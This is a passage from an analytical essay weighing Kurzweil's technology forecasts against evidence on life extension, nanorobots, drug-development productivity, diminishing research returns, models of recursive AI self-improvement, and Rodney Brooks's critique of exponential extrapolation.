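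De Grey objects that Olshansky's data cannot support the title of his paper, which calls radical life extension "implausible" this century. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, he agrees that a large further rise would require breakthroughs against ageing itself, but says the paper gives no grounds for thinking them implausible. Olshansky and his colleagues partly concede this, saying their limits "are not brick walls". In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already born would live to 150. Austad says the study does not change the bet at all. Both men had assumed from the start that living that long would take a breakthrough.

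Animal studies give some reason to expect that a treatment will eventually extend human lifespan. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin lengthen animals' lives by delaying many diseases together, whereas doctors treat people for one disease at a time. Past trends in human lifespan therefore don't show what delaying many diseases together would do for people.

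This is a sound answer to the claim that escape velocity is impossible, but it does not help Kurzweil predict when it will arrive. He normally asks critics to trust a long trend over their doubts about the next invention. The long trend in life expectancy runs against his forecast, and he has to rely on an invention that no one has yet shown to work in people. He extrapolates the power of biologists' tools rather than life expectancy itself, and assumes that longer lives will follow.

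### Machines in the bloodstream

Kurzweil expects the larger gains to come from nanorobots. One design he cites, by Robert Freitas, is an artificial red blood cell called a respirocyte. By his account, someone who replaced a tenth of their red cells with respirocytes could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing. His account of how such devices would be made relies on the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for "molecular assemblers", machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions.

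Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he answered "never" to the question of how soon such robots would appear. He had two objections, which C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* calls the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. The first is that chemical bonding depends on all the atoms around the reaction site, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them, and the fingers would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second is that an atom would tend to stick to the finger that held it and might not come off in the right place. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that these are objections to building by position, although Smalley used them to dismiss robots that copy themselves.

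Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need them. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids one at a time without gripping every atom. It brings the right molecules together, and they bond through ordinary chemical reactions.

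Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers work like enzymes, he said, they must work in water, where chemistry cannot produce materials such as steel or silicon crystal. Drexler wrote in 2004 that no scientist he had heard of would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water (letter in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*). His objection was right, since chemists routinely carry out precise reactions in dry solvents. But while the ribosome proves that soft, wet machines can build proteins, it is much weaker evidence that rigid machines can build diamond or copies of themselves. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and expected assembly by the 2020s, but no one has built an assembler.

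The physicist Richard Jones made a better case against nanorobots because he did not claim that they break any physical law. Drexler had argued that engineers with stronger materials should easily outdo biology, which is limited to soft proteins and the accidents of evolution. Jones set out the difficulties in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. The Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) lists them as low Reynolds numbers, Brownian motion and strong surface forces.

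The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia with the drag of the fluid around it:

Re = ρvL / η

The Reynolds number of an object moving through a fluid is ρvL/η, where ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its size and η the fluid's viscosity. It is about two million for a human swimmer and about 0.001 for a ten-micrometre robot moving through water at a tenth of a millimetre a second. Such a robot stops almost the moment it stops pushing. Surface forces also matter far more at this scale, so parts tend to stick together. Proteins in the blood quickly coat any foreign object.

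Brownian motion is the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. A part held in place with stiffness k shakes by a typical distance of

Δx = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives 0.02 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. A part a hundred times softer shakes by ten times as much, too far for work that needs atomic precision. This is why Drexler wanted stiff, diamond-like materials. *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that scanning probe microscopes have positioned atoms precisely at room temperature for decades. But those microscopes are large instruments that sit on a bench and hold their tips over clean surfaces. A robot in an artery would have to carry its own stiff frame, power supply and controls through a crowded, sticky fluid.

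Jones proposed using biology's methods instead. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* discusses a later article in which he concluded that medical nanobots would be "more bio than bot". Medicine has mostly taken that approach since. Doctors now treat some blood cancers by removing a patient's immune cells, adding a gene that makes them attack the cancer, and putting them back. Hundreds of millions of people have received vaccines in which fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide, with no motors or computers, carry RNA into cells.

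Kurzweil often cited as evidence an experiment in which a device with seven-nanometre pores cured diabetes in rats by letting insulin out and keeping antibodies out. In his 2008 column, he predicted that such devices would become a billion times more powerful in 25 years. But the device works as a filter, which faster computing does not improve.

The closest thing to Kurzweil's nanorobots is a swimming robot with its own tiny computer and temperature sensor, which researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described in December 2025. It measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, more than 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. It runs on light, so it could not power itself deep inside the body. The robot fits Kurzweil's view that computers will keep shrinking, but building a working respirocyte by the 2030s would also require solutions for power, movement and the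 immune system, none of which has a price-performance curve.

### From laboratory to patient

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. In phase I, researchers give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase II tests whether it seems to work, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. The regulator then reviews the results. The American biotechnology trade association BIO tracked drugs through these stages from 2011 to 2020.

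| Stage | Average duration | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Drugs take an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of trials to patients, and about 8% of those that enter trials get that far. Project Syndicate's *Biomedicine in Reverse* uses a different count, in which the chance of approval fell from 23.9% in 1997 to 10.4%. At the average pace, a drug that reaches patients at the end of 2030 would have entered trials in mid-2020.

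Kurzweil anticipates "bureaucratic resistance" to faster methods, but regulatory review takes only an eighth of development time. Researchers spend most of the rest recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them. Regulators also influence how long that takes, because they decide how much evidence a company must provide.

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell describes it as a hundredfold decline over sixty years. DNA sequencing became ten billion times cheaper in the same decades, according to Molecule. A 2020 paper that Scannell co-wrote found some improvement after 2010, but Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*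 reports that his newer figures show the decline continuing.

*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, a summary by Yao (2021), lists three main causes of the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency. The first is stricter regulation. The second is that each new drug has to improve on the good, cheap ones that already exist. The third is that companies switched to screening huge numbers of compounds against single molecular targets, although they understood the diseases poorly.

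The last cause explains how better tools could coincide with worse results. Companies choose compounds by testing them on stand-ins for patients, such as cell cultures and mice. Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that raising the correlation between a stand-in's results and patients' results by 0.1 can be worth more than testing ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many compounds. Cheaper sequencing and screening let researchers test more compounds, but did not necessarily make the stand-ins better at predicting patients' results. Drug research is the most direct evidence against Kurzweil's premise, because its information technologies improved for sixty years, as he said they would, while its output per dollar fell.

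### What AI can speed up

AI might break this pattern if its predictions about patients are better as well as faster. A 2024 review in Drug Discovery Today counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase I, of which 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. Of the ten that had finished phase II, four succeeded. If those rates held and later stages stayed the same, about 18% of drugs would reach patients instead of 8%, enough to undo roughly eleven years of Eroom's law. But four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, and the ordinary 29% is well within that range. Phase II also matters most here because it is where researchers first find out whether they chose the right target.

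The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule, and got from target to molecule in about 18 months, a stage that often takes several years. In a phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people. In the same year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its most advanced drug after early signs of benefit faded in longer follow-up.

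Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib went further, succeeding in phase III in December 2025. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations along with machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. Regulators had not approved any drug designed with AI by the end of 2025.

Kurzweil proposes to speed up slow trials by simulating them. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, simulators will produce some of the key safety and efficacy data in hours, using far more virtual patients than any real trial could enrol. He told Science Friday that AlphaFold had got the shapes of 200 million proteins "exactly correct". The shapes are predictions, and AlphaFold rates many parts of them as unreliable. Knowing a protein's shape also does little to predict what happens to a patient when a drug blocks it. Pfizer knew which enzyme the failed drug torcetrapib blocked, and a simulator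 built on the cardiology of 2006 would probably have recommended it. Simulated trials can replace real ones only after researchers have checked them against many real ones. In 2025 the American drug regulator announced plans to replace some animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue, but human trials remain.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful version of the optimistic case. In an October 2024 essay, also called "Machines of Loving Grace", he asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws protect people in experiments. Intelligence cannot remove these limits directly, but it can get around some of them by designing better experiments, running many at once and inventing new instruments.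 He estimates that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He rejects the idea that it could do so in days or weeks.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so doctors need many patients and a long time to detect the benefit. Covid vaccines support this view. American regulators authorised the first one 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Of the 170 people who fell ill with Covid in its main trial, 162 had received the placebo, so the benefit was obvious within months.

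He is less convincing on lifespan. He suggests that human life could double to about 150 years, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Kurzweil makes the same argument, starting from a life expectancy of 37 in 1800. Andrade and colleagues show that much of that rise came from fewer children dying. In Switzerland, lower mortality among children under five accounted for nearly half of the gains for people born between 1900 and 1938, and medicine cannot repeat those gains.

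A treatment for ageing is also harder to test than a vaccine, because its main benefit appears years later. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have planned to test whether the diabetes drug metformin delays age-related disease by following 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years, but by 2025 they had still not raised the money to start. Amodei's solution is a reliable biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that would show within months whether a treatment had slowed ageing. Scientists have several candidates, most of them based on chemical marks on DNA. Before relying on one, they would have to show that people whose score improves on a treatment go on to live longer, and the first such study would take years. They can't assume this link, because a treatment can improve a biomarker without improving health. Several drugs raised HDL cholesterol, for example, but did not prevent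 heart attacks.

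## Whether research itself speeds up

Drug research became less productive while its tools improved, which fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil's claim that each advance helps people make the next one. If each advance also leaves harder problems to solve, progress will slow unless people put more and more work into it. Critics have looked for signs of this in the history of invention, in the chip industry, in national accounts and, most recently, inside AI companies.

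### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The bell-shaped curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873. He estimated that humanity had reached 85% of an economic limit to technology by 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. According to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Modis took a middle position and expected a long, slow decline.

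Reason's *Creative Accounting* called the list of events subjective, and Huebner admits it is. Dividing the number of innovations by population is a bigger problem. He did this because each inventor should invent more when there is more technology to build on, and the per-person rate is a fair test of that idea. But how fast technology accumulates depends on the total number of inventions, not the number per person. On Huebner's own fitted curve, the annual total rises from a little over 20 important innovations in 1873 to about 40 around 1980, and is still about 34 in 2004.

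Huebner's second measure, patents granted to US residents per head, peaked in 1916. Reason notes that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. By 2019 it had passed the peak, at about 500 patents per million people compared with fewer than 400 in the best decade in Huebner's data. The recovery removes the support Huebner drew from the earlier fall, but it doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive, because patent counts also depend on the law and on companies' filing habits.

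He offered another explanation for the decline, that people were approaching the limits of the human brain, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that might reverse it. Kurzweil could accept this explanation without changing his predicted dates.

### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have a better way to study the question, which is to choose fields where progress has a natural unit and count the research that went into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

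growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage growth produced per researcher. The number of researchers is calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. Chip density grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but by 2014 each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, and growth remained steady because the increase in researchers offset that decline.

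By these figures, each doubling of density took about 14% more work than the one before. If the chip industry had kept its 1971 workforce, it would still have made progress, but at a falling rate. Assuming the difficulty depends only on the density already reached, the industry would have managed about ten doublings by 2014 instead of nearly 22, and chips would have become about a thousand times denser than in 1971 instead of three million times.

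This challenges Kurzweil's explanation of his curve, though not the curve itself. In his equations, doubling the money spent on computing halves the time that knowledge takes to double. If research effort is a fair stand-in for that money, its 18-fold increase should have cut the doubling time of chip density from two years to about six weeks, but the doubling time stayed at around two years. Kurzweil treats rising spending as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but the chip industry needed rising effort just to keep growth exponential.

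Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again takes more people than the first doubling did. Exponential growth may be a strange thing to expect. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But Kurzweil does expect exponential growth, so the objection weakens his forecasts more than it weakens their paper.

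Kurzweil could naturally answer that research productivity falls within one technology until another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Bloom and colleagues tested a version of this by looking at the whole American economy, where new kinds of product should make up for exhausted ones. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while the growth rate of economic productivity fell by a little under half, so each researcher's contribution to growth fell by a factor of 41. They found similar declines in the productivity of research on seed yields (about 5% a year) and on the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up that found the same outside the United States. The national figure is the least reliable of these because economic growth depends on much besides research, a problem that doesn't affect the chip figures.

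### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) what the economy would look like if a singularity were approaching. He points out that people cannot eat the output of an iPhone. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily information can replace the other inputs.

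Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that output Y comes from information I and everything else S, with equal weights:

Y = (½·I^r + ½·S^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

If both inputs start at 1 and information alone becomes a million times more plentiful, output rises about 250,000-fold when σ is 2, because information can substitute for the scarce inputs. When σ is one half, the scarce inputs are a bottleneck, and output never quite doubles, however much information is added.

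Nordhaus first compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, and found that goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a smaller share of spending. As computing gets cheaper, consumers spend relatively more on things computing hasn't made cheap, which holds back overall growth.

He then tested production. In one of his simulations, with σ at 1.25 and technology improving capital by 10% a year, economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, which discusses his first draft, reports that he used such models to predict six trends that should appear before a singularity, and that four were inconsistent with the data. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing down. Capital owners' share of national income should also approach 100%. A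 forum summary of the study, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, reports his conclusion that no singularity is likely before 2100.

Later data look a little better for Kurzweil. American labour productivity grew by more than 2% a year on average from 2023 to 2025, faster than in the 2010s but slower than around 2000. Workers' share of business output fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, so capital's share is rising but is still far below 100%. It is unclear how much AI contributed to either change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

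A singularity that began inside AI laboratories would also be slow to show up in national accounts. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which produce goods and services. Narrow abilities could improve at an accelerating rate while the economy grew at its usual pace. Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that computers had not transformed the economy by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about when AI will do so.

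### The slowest step

Bottlenecks also occur inside research. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. When a fraction f of the time goes on steps that become s times faster, then

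overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If certain steps take up 90% of the time a research project needs, making them 100 times faster makes the whole project about 9.2 times faster. If those steps took no time at all, the project would be 10 times faster.

The computing power needed for experiments may well limit how fast AI research can go. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. An AI system may think of a new training method in a second, but running it still takes computing power.

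Thorstad says that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. That goes too far, because the formula limits the speed of research but doesn't stop it. A field that moved ten times as fast would do a decade's work in a year, which is slow only compared with the explosions Thorstad has in mind. Researchers can also find ways around a slow step, for instance by testing ideas on smaller models first.

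### The condition for runaway improvement

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling A halves the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Hold the number of human researchers and the supply of computers fixed, and suppose that AI systems help with the research. Then

dA/dt = c·A^p

where c sets the initial pace. The exponent p plays the same part as in Kurzweil's equations for the growth of knowledge. It combines two effects: past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which do more research. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so improvement runs away if p is greater than 1 and slows down if p is less than 1. The table shows a case on each side of the threshold, with a first doubling that takes one year.

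| p | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

With p at 1.2, A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so p would have to fall at some point, and the acceleration would be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give one reason p might fall early, which is that software already running at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

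With no growth in the workforce, chip design corresponds to a p of about 0.8. If algorithms are no easier to improve than chips, AI's own contribution to research must add more than 0.2 to raise p above 1. Under this equation, progress could slow down even if machines did all the research, if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find. So it doesn't follow, as I. J. Good thought it did, that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

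*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, small improvements build on one another from one generation of AI to the next. AI could pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress could be very fast below it, for example if companies buy more chips. A year of rapid progress therefore doesn't show whether AI has passed the threshold.

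### Thorstad and Naam against Gwern

Thorstad expects diminishing returns to keep AI below the threshold for most of the way to superhuman intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He anticipates the objection that AIs doing research may not tire or forget as people do, but answers that good ideas would still become harder to find.

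This is right about the difficulty of the problems, but progress also depends on the amount of effort. A human workforce grows slowly, but a company can copy an AI researcher onto as many computers as it can afford, and each improvement may make every copy better at the work. Whether that outweighs the growing difficulty depends on the value of p, which the example of the pond doesn't give.

Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponentially growing computing power brought only linear gains.

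Whether improvement is linear, however, depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad's question about which scale measures intelligence is fair, but so far nobody on either side has a good answer.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued mathematically against a rapid takeoff in two blog posts. Like Lanier, he stressed that many problems become much harder as they get bigger, and he suspected that designing a mind is one of them. If the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence required, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

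The 70% figure contradicts Naam's own example. He gets it by taking the square root of 2, which is 1.41, and dividing by 2. By that rule, the human team, with an intelligence of 1, could only have built an AI of intelligence 1. If the team did build one of intelligence 2, that AI could build a successor of 2.83 under the same square law, followed by 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards a limit of 4. In his second post, Naam uses a model of this kind and correctly concludes that improvement levels off.

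The limit of 4 comes from another assumption, that each AI designs its successor from scratch in a fixed amount of time. If each AI instead continues where the last one stopped, the square law gives linear growth with no ceiling. Linear growth is not an explosion, so Naam's argument against one still holds. But the exponential growth Kurzweil expects would then depend on a growing supply of computers.

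The essayist Gwern Branwen answers Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He writes that an AI need never design a successor stupider than itself, since it could copy itself. He also argues that results about a problem's difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a classic example of a problem that quickly gets harder as cities are added, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. AlphaFold likewise predicts the shapes of proteins without exactly simulating their physics.

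More importantly, Gwern argues that even diminishing returns can have enormous consequences. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans run the planet. Small advantages also add up. He calculates that a chess program expected to win 94% of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

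Gwern and Naam are partly arguing about different things. Naam denies that an AI would become godlike almost instantly, while Gwern denies that slower or limited improvement would be harmless or unimportant. Gwern gives good reasons to think that machines could far exceed human ability even if p is below 1. But he doesn't show that p is above 1, and his reply doesn't support Kurzweil's dates.

### AI research in 2026

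Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, have tried to measure how close AI is to the threshold. They write the condition as a product of three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithms > 1

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They set the first quantity at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

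To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower. AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit at that time, but Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

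The result depends heavily on the inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But employees reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

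Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from asking chatbots for snippets of code to letting agents write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also reports that each engineer was adding about eight times as many lines of code a day by mid-2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a good idea may need only a few. The quality of research decisions is a more relevant measure, and one of Anthropic's models made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

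OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But AI can do a large share of the work and speed up research only modestly. By the bottleneck formula, if a quarter of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.33. AI also helps with the rest, so the true effect could be larger.

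Progress in AI has also relied on more and more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the world's AI computing capacity has been more than tripling every year. So far AI resembles the chip industry that Bloom and colleagues studied, where steady progress depended on rapidly growing inputs.

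## Rodney Brooks on exponentials and the speed of deployment

A better algorithm helps a factory only after someone installs it there. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who introduced Kurzweil at the 2006 MIT debate, thinks forecasters badly underestimate how long that takes. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of robots to factories between 2012 and 2018.

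### Where Brooks agrees with Kurzweil

Brooks dismisses arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. When Lanier wrote in 2000 that AI rested on "an intellectual mistake", Brooks called him "a closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. Kurzweil quotes the remark with approval in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. In *People are Morphing into Machines*, Brooks (2000) expected people to merge with their technology so thoroughly that no purely human race would be left for robots to take over from.

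Kurzweil (2002), reviewing Brooks's book in *Review of Flesh and Machines*, wrote that both men also expected computers to match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. But Brooks complained that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software, and that he neglected the body and the brain's "bath of neurotransmitters and hormones". Kurzweil answered that these chemicals carry little information and are easier to model than neurons, and that engineers could give machines robotic or virtual bodies. Language models have since learned to write and program without hormones or bodies, so Brooks's objection does not hold for those abilities. It may still hold for physical skill, since robots remain much clumsier than people. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, expects the dexterity of robots in everyday use to stay "pathetic" compared with that of human hands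 beyond 2036.

Brooks once wrote about exponentials almost as enthusiastically as Kurzweil. In *The Other Exponentials*, a 2004 MIT Technology Review column that ends "Bring them on!", he noted that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled from 10 to 20 gigabytes in a year. After twenty more years of doubling, he calculated, an iPod would hold 20 million gigabytes, enough for every film ever made. He also calculated from the falling price of DNA sequencing that reading a person's genome would cost $32,000 by 2020.

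The highest-capacity iPhone of 2024 held about 1,000 gigabytes, a twenty-thousandth of what he had projected. But sequencing a genome cost about $700 by 2020, roughly a forty-fifth of his figure. In 2004, nobody could have told from the past data that the storage extrapolation would prove far too optimistic and the sequencing one far too pessimistic.

### Seven mistakes

In September 2017, Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017), which listed the errors he thought lay behind forecasts of mass unemployment, the Singularity and hostile machines. MIT Technology Review published an adapted version a month later as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*.

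People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run, a rule known as Amara's law after the forecaster Roy Amara. They treat imagined technology as magic. They see a machine perform one task and assume it has the general competence of a person who can do the same task. "Suitcase words" such as "learning", which have many meanings, mislead them. They assume that exponential growth will continue. Like Hollywood scriptwriters, they imagine one new invention in a world where nothing else has changed. They also underestimate how long it takes to deploy an invention that works.

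Brooks's example of Amara's law is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The first satellites went up in 1978, the programme was repeatedly close to cancellation in the 1980s, and the armed forces first used it in combat in 1991. Today it also keeps electricity grids synchronised, which nobody planned. Brooks therefore expects AI to matter more in the long run than most people think. He disagrees with Kurzweil about how long the long run is, and Amara's law does not settle that. The law fits Kurzweil's exponential view rather well. A straight line drawn through two points on an exponential curve lies above the curve between the points and below it afterwards. People who expected steady progress and got exponential progress would therefore overestimate the short-term effects and underestimate the long-term ones, as Amara described.

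### Why the iPod stopped doubling

By 2017 Brooks was using the iPod to warn against extrapolating exponential growth. For $400 or less, a buyer got 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. (His 2004 column puts the first two figures a year later, but Apple's prices at the time fit the dates given here.) While running his MIT laboratory, he had shown sponsors these numbers and asked what people would do with so much memory. If capacity had doubled every year after 2007, a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year cost much more and held 256 gigabytes.

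Yearly doubling slightly overstates the trend, since the figures doubled only four times in five years. At that pace the 2017 iPod would have held about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times as much as the iPhone.

Brooks says the growth stopped because the device could already hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, so there was no money in adding more storage. That is only part of the explanation, because the hard disks inside iPods were also improving more slowly. Hitachi released the first one-terabyte disk in 2007 for $399, and ten years later the same money bought about ten terabytes, a doubling every three years. At that rate, an iPod would have held about 1,600 gigabytes in 2017. Weaker demand and the switch to more expensive flash memory must explain the remaining sixfold shortfall.

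Demand for storage weakened partly because wireless connections became fast enough for streaming. A teenager in 2024 could watch a vast number of films on a phone without storing any of them. Brooks had predicted the faster connections in the same 2004 column but did not notice that they would make the storage unnecessary. A forecaster can thus be nearly right about what people will be able to do even if the growth trend behind the forecast does not continue.

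Kurzweil's theory allows for a single product's growth to level off, and computing as a whole still has customers, since AI companies buy as much of it as they can. But a new technology will take over from one that has reached its limits only if buyers still want more of the same thing, as Modis also argued about pocket calculators.

Brooks also explains why Moore's law lasted so long. A digital circuit only has to detect whether a charge is present, and it can still do this reliably as its parts shrink, until they hold so few electrons that quantum effects interfere. Few other machines can shrink like this and still do their job. A car has to carry people and a robot's hand has to lift a saucepan, so cheaper chips improve their controls but not their motors, batteries or joints.

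Brooks was less convincing about AI itself. In 2017 he called the success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "an isolated event" thirty years in the making, and said no law predicted how often such events would occur. Three years later, researchers at OpenAI found that the prediction errors of language models fall along a smooth curve as the models get more computing power, data and parameters. Returns diminish along the curve, because cutting the error by the same proportion again means multiplying the computing power by the same large factor. The curve still gave companies a reason to expect steady improvement from spending more. They got that improvement, and AI progressed considerably more regularly than Brooks had expected.

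### Exponential growth towards a distant target

Brooks's 2026 scorecard includes an example from quantum computing. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to produce them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do this far faster than an ordinary one. In 2001 a group at IBM used a small quantum computer to factor 15, which takes four binary digits, or bits, to write, into 3 and 5. Brooks reports that the record had reached 35 bits by late 2024.

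Each extra bit doubles the size of the number, so the record doubled 31 times in 23 years, or about once every nine months. That is faster than Moore's law. But the smallest numbers in commercial encryption have 1,024 bits, and Brooks says that reaching them at this rate could take another 500 years. The actual arithmetic is worse:

(1,024 − 35) bits ÷ (31 bits / 23 years) ≈ 730 years

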